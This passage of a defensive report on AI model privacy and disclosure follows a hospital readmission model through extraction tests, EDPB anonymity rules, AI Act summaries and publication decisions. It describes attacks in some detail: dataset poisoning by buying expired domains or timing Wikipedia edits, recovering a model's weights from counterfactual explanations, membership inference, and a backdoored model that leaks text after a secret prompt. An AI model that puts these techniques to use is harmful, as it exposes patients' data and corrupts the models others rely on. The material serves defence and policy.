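Mitchell and colleagues tested extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checking whether it completed the next ten with at most five errors. They compared the results with those for the controls to allow for lucky guesses. The hospital should also try to extract real patients' names and numbers, and repeat each prompt many times. If it recovers none of the 500 planted letters, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

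The group should choose its thresholds before it sees any results, when nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a failure. It might refuse to release the model if the model outputs any real patient's details, or if the membership test finds more than 1% of the planted letters at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The test record should include the model and data versions, canaries, prompts, settings, results, and the name of whoever approved the release. ETSI recommends using independent testers, sharing the findings with system operators, and testing again after every major update. It also requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on any model released by someone else that they plan to use.

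Mitchell and colleagues call a clean test result "a necessary but often insufficient condition" for considering a model private. Che and colleagues show that membership tests and extraction tests can disagree about the same model. They built a model that reproduced a text word for word after a single secret prompt, although the usual membership tests found nothing. Someone who controls the training would have to build such a model on purpose, so this matters most to a hospital that pays an outside firm to train one.

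Some organisations keep the model private and release only synthetic records that it generates. Mitchell and colleagues tested how safe this is by training a second model on 100,000 generated emails and checking whether it leaked the canaries. The second model leaked much less than the original, but they could still recover parts of some canaries.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In the EU, the results of these tests can affect whether a model's owner has to treat its weights as personal data, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how to decide whether a model is anonymous in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority.

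According to the EDPB, a model trained on personal data is not anonymous by default. To count as anonymous, it must pose an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant risk that someone could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

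The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant" and expects authorities to decide case by case, looking at how the developer selected and reduced the data, how it trained the model, what it did to limit the outputs, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference, extraction and inversion. A model open to the public may need more thorough testing than one that only employees can use. The developer has to document all this, and an authority that can't confirm the claim from the documents may conclude that the developer has not met its GDPR duties.

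The hospital group would have a reasonable case for the readmission model if it merged the rare-disease feature into a broader one, trained with a small epsilon and kept good records of its tests. A chatbot fine-tuned on discharge letters would be much harder to defend, especially if the group published the weights, because anyone could then remove a filter. Even a successful claim may not last, since the EDPB's test depends on what attackers can do and attacks improve.

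## Deciding what to publish about a model and its training data

Tests show the hospital group what outsiders can learn from a model's answers, but the group also has to decide what to disclose in journal articles, contracts and public documents. Official guidance looks contradictory, because ENISA advises organisations to reveal less while ETSI and the EU's AI Act call for more documentation and sharing.

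### Recording is not publishing

ENISA's 2021 report lists reducing the available information about a model as a security control. The control applies at every stage of the life cycle and covers information about the training data. ENISA's example is not publishing the model in open source. It links too much public information to four threats: evasion, oracle attacks, disclosure of the model, and compromise of the software around it. It acknowledges that users and development teams sometimes want open models, and warns that attackers have often succeeded with very little information.

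The ETSI standard requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It recommends, but does not require, logging page addresses and sharing the documentation with others. ETSI suggests that the documentation cover the sources of fine-tuning data, the model's limitations, its guardrails and the ways it might fail.

An organisation can follow most of this advice at once because it can document information without publishing it. ENISA itself tells teams to document a system's design, configuration and intended use, and lists missing documentation as a cause of human error. A developer that keeps a full log of web addresses on a restricted server follows both bodies' advice.

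The two still conflict in places. Under the ETSI standard, a developer that finds a security threat it can't resolve must tell the system operators, who must tell the end-users. The hospital group would therefore have to tell its ten clinics that a user can reconstruct the readmission model from its answers. A dishonest clinic might then try it. But the method has been public since 2016, and the honest clinics need to know they shouldn't rely on the model staying secret.

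### What the AI Act makes public

The AI Act goes further for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must publish a summary of the training content and supply documentation to the authorities and to companies that build on the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that suspects its model supplier of breaking these rules can complain to the European Commission through a special channel, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes.

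The public summary follows a compulsory form, which the Commission issued in July 2025. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks for different amounts of detail depending on where the data came from:

| Source of the training data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets (each over 3% of the public data of its type) | The name of each dataset and a link |
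| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the provider scraped itself | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| The provider's own users | Whether it used their data, and from which services |
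| Answers from other AI models | The names of any general-purpose models on the market |

Small companies list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Companies don't have to reveal the exact mix of sources, and they report the size of the text as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models in it could differ in data size by a factor of almost 10,000.

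Under the requirement in the last row of the table, a company that distilled Claude by training its own model on Claude's answers would have to name Claude if it sold that model in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the data. A distiller that had already lied about its identity to open accounts might lie on the form too, though it would risk a fine.

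The Act exempts some open-source models from other documentation duties, but the European Commission says this exemption doesn't cover the summary. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027, and they may explain any gaps that would take disproportionate effort to fill, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

None of this applies to the readmission model, because it does only one thing. The rules could apply to the hospital group if it changed a general-purpose language model enough to become the provider of the modified model, and then put that model on the market. The group's summary would have to name the original model but would otherwise cover only the data the group had added. The summary does not cover letters that a chatbot only looks up while answering, unless the model is also trained on them.

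### How attackers can use a list of sources

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows why lists of web addresses need care. The organisations that compile very large datasets often distribute only an index of addresses, and each developer downloads the content. The pages change while the index stays the same for years. Domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them.

Suppose a dataset's index lists 3,000 photographs on the website of a camera club that has closed. An attacker buys the lapsed domain and puts new images at the same 3,000 addresses. Anyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the attacker's images instead of the ones the index's compilers saw. The paper calls this split-view poisoning and notes that attackers already routinely buy expired domains to exploit the trust still attached to them.

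The paper's other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets that copy pages anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia's, so the attacker doesn't need to own a website. Wikipedia's official copying process goes through the articles in a fixed, documented order. If a program copies a million articles in order over ten days at a steady rate, it reaches article 250,000 after two and a half days. An attacker who changes that article a few minutes earlier gets the false version into the dataset, even if a volunteer editor corrects the live page within half an hour.

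These attackers benefit from knowing the exact address of data that will be downloaded later. They can't use a list of domains collected for a finished model to change that model, but they can use it to try to influence the next one. If a provider scraped 2 million domains, its public summary will contain 200,000 domain names, and an attacker can watch for those that expire. The provider can protect itself by checking whether a domain has changed hands before collecting from it again.

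Dataset compilers can publish a hash of each item alongside its address, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. This also discards pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected spelling mistake. Wikipedia's copying process would be harder to exploit if it visited articles in a random order, or copied a version of each article from some days earlier that editors had had time to correct.

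If providers withheld the list altogether, site owners would not know whether to object to the use of their work, and people who heard of a poisoned site couldn't find out which models it affected. As a compromise, the European Commission recommends that providers voluntarily tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site outside the published top 10% of domains. A provider that does this should check who owned the domain on the date of collection, since an attacker who has just bought an expired domain can prove current ownership.

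### Design, samples and test results

A model's architecture and size are less useful to attackers than they may seem. One recent method for reconstructing small networks works without the architecture, and researchers measured the last layer of OpenAI's models just by querying them. Buyers need the size to work out what hardware the model requires, and the architecture to judge which known weaknesses apply to it.

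The name of the original model behind a fine-tuned one is more sensitive, because comparing the two models makes membership inference easier. But licences often require developers to name the original model, and so does the EU summary. The hospital group should assume that an attacker will know the name, and rely on removing patients' details before training.

All ten clinics already have the readmission model's list of 40 features, because they need it to send requests. Publishing the list would also reveal it to outsiders, but they can't use it to attack the model without access to its answers or weights.

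Publishing samples of real training data does more harm. Each record exposes a person, and a large enough sample also lets attackers build shadow models or substitutes. ENISA describes an evasion attack in which someone trains a substitute on data similar to the target's, finds inputs that fool it, and tries them on the real system. A bank that published a realistic sample of its transactions would help fraudsters practise this attack. A sample of invented records is safer, provided it was not generated by a model that had memorised real ones, and it still shows researchers the format and units, which is often all they want.

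Test results are most useful to patients and doctors when they are reported separately for different groups, since a model that works well on average may fail for people over 85. Patients in small groups then need privacy protection, and leaving their group out of the report isn't always enough. Suppose the hospital reports that 300 of its 2,000 test patients were readmitted within 30 days, and gives the figures for every diagnosis except one that only two patients had. The published diagnoses add up to 1,998 patients, of whom 298 were readmitted. Anyone can subtract these figures from the totals and learn that both missing patients were readmitted. Merging the two patients into a larger category can prevent this.

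If testing produces a list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, the developer and the operators need the list, but the public needs only the prompts' success rate and a description of the weakness. ETSI recommends that developers share test findings with operators, and a developer can do so under a confidentiality agreement until it has fixed the problem.

Deciding whether to publish a system prompt is easy. Operators should write system prompts on the assumption that users can read them, so publishing one adds little risk, and it shows users which instructions shape the answers. An attacker may still look for wording to exploit, so rules for detecting abuse belong in a separate filter. ETSI also recommends logging every change to a system prompt, which lets an operator work out which version produced a harmful answer.

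### Explaining individual decisions

An explanation of a high risk score may help a doctor spot a typing error, such as 11 earlier admissions instead of one. ETSI recommends designing systems so that people can easily assess the outputs, for example by making them explainable. ENISA also recommends explainable models, even if that means simplifying them, and notes that data protection law may require them. But it warns that a decision that is easier to understand can also be easier to manipulate with a crafted input.

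Explanations can also undo other protections. Stating each feature's exact contribution reveals the weights, and other types of explanation leak information in less obvious ways.

Suppose the hospital's API hides the probabilities and returns only "follow-up" or "no follow-up", with the cut-off at a risk of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of zero. For a patient with three earlier admissions and a score of 0.18, it adds that the answer would have been different below 2.4 admissions. A patient with 2.4 admissions and otherwise identical values therefore sits exactly on the cut-off:

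*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀ + b = 0*

Each such explanation gives the attacker one equation. Forty independent ones are enough to work out all the weights and *b* relative to one another. Researchers who had only labels needed about 2,050 queries on average to do the same. The hospital can make this much harder by giving whole numbers. The doctor learns as much from "two admissions instead of three" as from 2.4, but the attacker learns only that the cut-off lies between two and three.

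Some explanations report sensitivity, meaning how fast the risk would change if a feature rose slightly. For the readmission model, this is:

*sensitivity to feature i = p × (1 − p) × wᵢ*

The weight is the same for every patient, but the first part depends on the model's confidence. It equals 0.25 at a predicted risk of 0.5, about 0.05 at 0.95 and 0.001 at 0.999. By comparing the sensitivities of two patients, an attacker can tell which prediction is more confident, even though the API hides the probabilities. The simplest membership attacks use this confidence. In a neural network, the sensitivity also changes for other reasons, so it is a less exact guide to confidence.

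The most dangerous kind of explanation shows similar cases from the training data. If a clinic is told that "the three most similar patients all came back" and can open those records, it is reading the training data. Even without names, someone who enters a neighbour's details and gets back an almost identical record learns that the neighbour was in the data and what happened to them next.

For most purposes, the hospital could list the three factors that raised the score most, in order but without numbers. An attacker can still learn from the order which contributions are larger, but needs far more answers to estimate the weights. An auditor checking whether the model treats patients fairly needs the exact contributions, and can read them on the group's own computers.

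### Openness and restraint

Supporters of publication often appeal to a principle from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, so that only the key needs to be secret. When a method is public, its designers can't rely on secrecy to hide its flaws, and outsiders can find those flaws.

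The principle applies well to the readmission model's architecture, feature list and training method, but badly to its weights and patient records. An army can replace a captured key in minutes, but a developer can replace stolen weights only by training again, and a patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis. Modern ciphers have also survived decades of public attack, while common learning algorithms have no comparable record or security proofs. A better reading for AI is that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, and that confidential weights and data need their own protection.

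There is good evidence that openness helps outside researchers. Banaei and colleagues could measure the effect of a single document on a language model only because the Allen Institute for AI had published the data, the code and the order of training. Most developers don't publish enough for such work. Most of the notable 2025 models in Stanford's 2026 AI Index were released through APIs, and very few came with their training code, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Outsiders then can't reproduce the results or test the models under conditions the developer didn't choose.

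Publishing a model's training recipe makes membership inference much easier for an attacker who can retrain the model from it. This hardly matters if the training data is public web pages, but it would be a serious loss of privacy if the data is patients' letters. The decision about what to publish therefore depends more on the data than on any general view of openness.

Withholding makes most sense for items that let an attacker prepare in private. Suppose a bank allows 1,000 queries a day to its fraud detector. A fraudster would need almost three years to test a million variations of a transaction, and the bank might notice. With a copy of the model's weights, the fraudster could test every variation on a laptop, where the bank's rate limits and logs have no effect, and send the bank only the one that worked.

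Publication is also permanent, whereas the hospital group can withhold its weights this year and still publish them next year. This is a reason to start with a small audience when the risks are unclear, though a fault that outsiders would have found stays in use in the meantime.

ENISA's remark that attackers need little information also weakens the case for blanket secrecy. If an attack works without an item, hiding that item does not prevent the attack. An item is worth withholding only if publishing it would make a particular attack noticeably easier or would directly expose someone.

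### Open weights and added risk

The risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what people could do with them that they can't do already. Almost any capable model can help someone write a fraudulent email, but releasing another adds little risk if better models are already free to download.

The gap between open and closed models gives a rough measure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag at about four months using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, and at 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open source and has an interest in reporting a small gap, but others report similar figures. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) estimated three months. Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026) found a longer lag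 of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

If a developer's model is no better than the best open models, releasing its weights adds little to what attackers can do in general. If a leading company released its best model, everyone would get the model's abilities some months early, and the company could no longer monitor or block people who misused it. Hackers could benefit greatly from getting those abilities six months early, because software owners need that time to find and fix flaws. The EU code's security exemption for models weaker than those already public rests on similar reasoning.

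This way of measuring risk has two weaknesses. Benchmarks compare what models can do, not the harm people do with them. The baseline also moves with every release. If each new open model is one month ahead of the last, no single developer adds much risk, but 12 releases give attackers a year's progress.

Open weights also have concrete benefits. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants on East African farmers' phones without needing a signal. Open weights can also protect confidentiality. A hospital that runs an open model on its own servers doesn't have to send patients' letters to another company's API.

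Open weights are less useful for inspecting the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the data description called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source. People can run and modify these models, but they can't check whether the training data contains poisoned pages or their own work. Mozilla reports that the United States debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

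General comparisons with other models are not enough to assess the risk to private data, because no other model contains what the hospital's patients told their doctors. If the group fine-tuned a chatbot on discharge letters and released it, the added risk would include everything the chatbot had memorised, even if better chatbots were already available.

### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they name their main data sources or report how much computing power they used. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

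The fall exaggerates the change in behaviour. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several stricter and added new companies. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

Some of the decline is real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about the model, a group of indicators that includes its size and architecture.

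Security can explain only part of this. A list of data sources might help an attacker, but it is hard to see how a model's energy bill or the wages of the people who labelled its data would. The spread of scores also suggests that companies withhold information more by choice than by necessity. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more, perhaps because their customers ask. Developers that release their model weights are not always open about other things. Wan and colleagues found that, among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

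The EU's compulsory summaries started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft. They scored each on up to 242 points, and converted the results to percentages for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights:

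| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

On the form's question of whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote in its document that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as its official summary. A high score also doesn't always mean that the public learned much. Bria scored well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

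The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Within weeks, it sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, which it didn't name, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks had to provide one and explain how they comply with copyright law, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

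Companies may face more duties. A Commission consultation that closed on November 3 asked about requiring them to disclose their web crawlers, keep records and submit to independent audits, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026). The Commission said the list didn't indicate its preferences. Independent audits would be the safest of these for security, since an auditor can check page addresses and dates without publishing them.

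### Sorting the hospital's information

The hospital group can decide about each item in its inventory in five steps:

1. Find out who wants the item and what they would do with it.
2. Check whether a law or contract requires or forbids sharing it.
3. Name the attack that it would make cheaper, assuming the attacker already has everything that the clinics know and the group has published.
4. Look for a version that serves the purpose and reveals less, such as invented patients in place of real ones.
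5. Give it to the smallest audience that meets the need, and record who decided and why.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because teams look at each document separately. Each of the hospital's published diagnoses is harmless on its own, but adding them up reveals two patients' outcomes. The group should therefore keep a copy of everything it has released and check each new item against those copies.

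| Item | Who may see it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, type of model, known weaknesses | Public | None |
| The 40 features and how the group prepares them | Public | No names of servers or databases |
| The 41 numbers | Public | Only after merging the rare-disease feature and passing the leak tests |
| Data sources | Public | Names of the hospitals and the years covered |
| Sample of the data | Public | Invented patients only |
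| Accuracy by type of patient | Public | At least ten patients per group, including any group that readers can work out by subtraction |
| System prompt, if the group adds a chatbot | Public | No passwords or names in it |
| Explanation of a patient's score | Operators (the clinics), who may tell the patient | No records of similar patients |
| Cut-off for follow-up care | Operators | The group compares some of the entered values with patients' files |
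| Exact counts for small groups | Auditors | On the group's own computers |
| Full leak tests, including the prompts and planted records | Auditors | The clinics get a summary |
| Weights of any chatbot fine-tuned on patients' letters | Staff only | Only the staff who run it |
| Training records, API logs, passwords | Staff only | Each person sees only what their job requires |

Any clinic can work out the 41 numbers within three days of ordinary use, so keeping them secret does little except protect the licence fees. Publishing them lets other hospitals check the model on their own patients. It also removes a larger risk, because clinics could calculate scores on their own computers, and the 200 patient records that the API receives every working day would no longer accumulate in the group's logs. The group would need to see only the patients whom the clinics refer for follow-up care.

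The group should still get its data protection officer's written agreement that the numbers count as anonymous. It should put a version number and an expiry date on the file, because it can't recall a faulty version. It should also publish a hash of the file so clinics can check that their copy is genuine. If licence income matters more to the group than outside checks, it could share the numbers only with clinics and auditors, but it would then have to keep protecting the logs.

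The group should also wait until several thousand new patients have joined the data before it publishes an updated model. If it retrains the model after adding only 50 patients from a small clinic and publishes both sets of weights, the difference between them depends mainly on those 50 people. Someone who already knew most of them could learn something about the rest.
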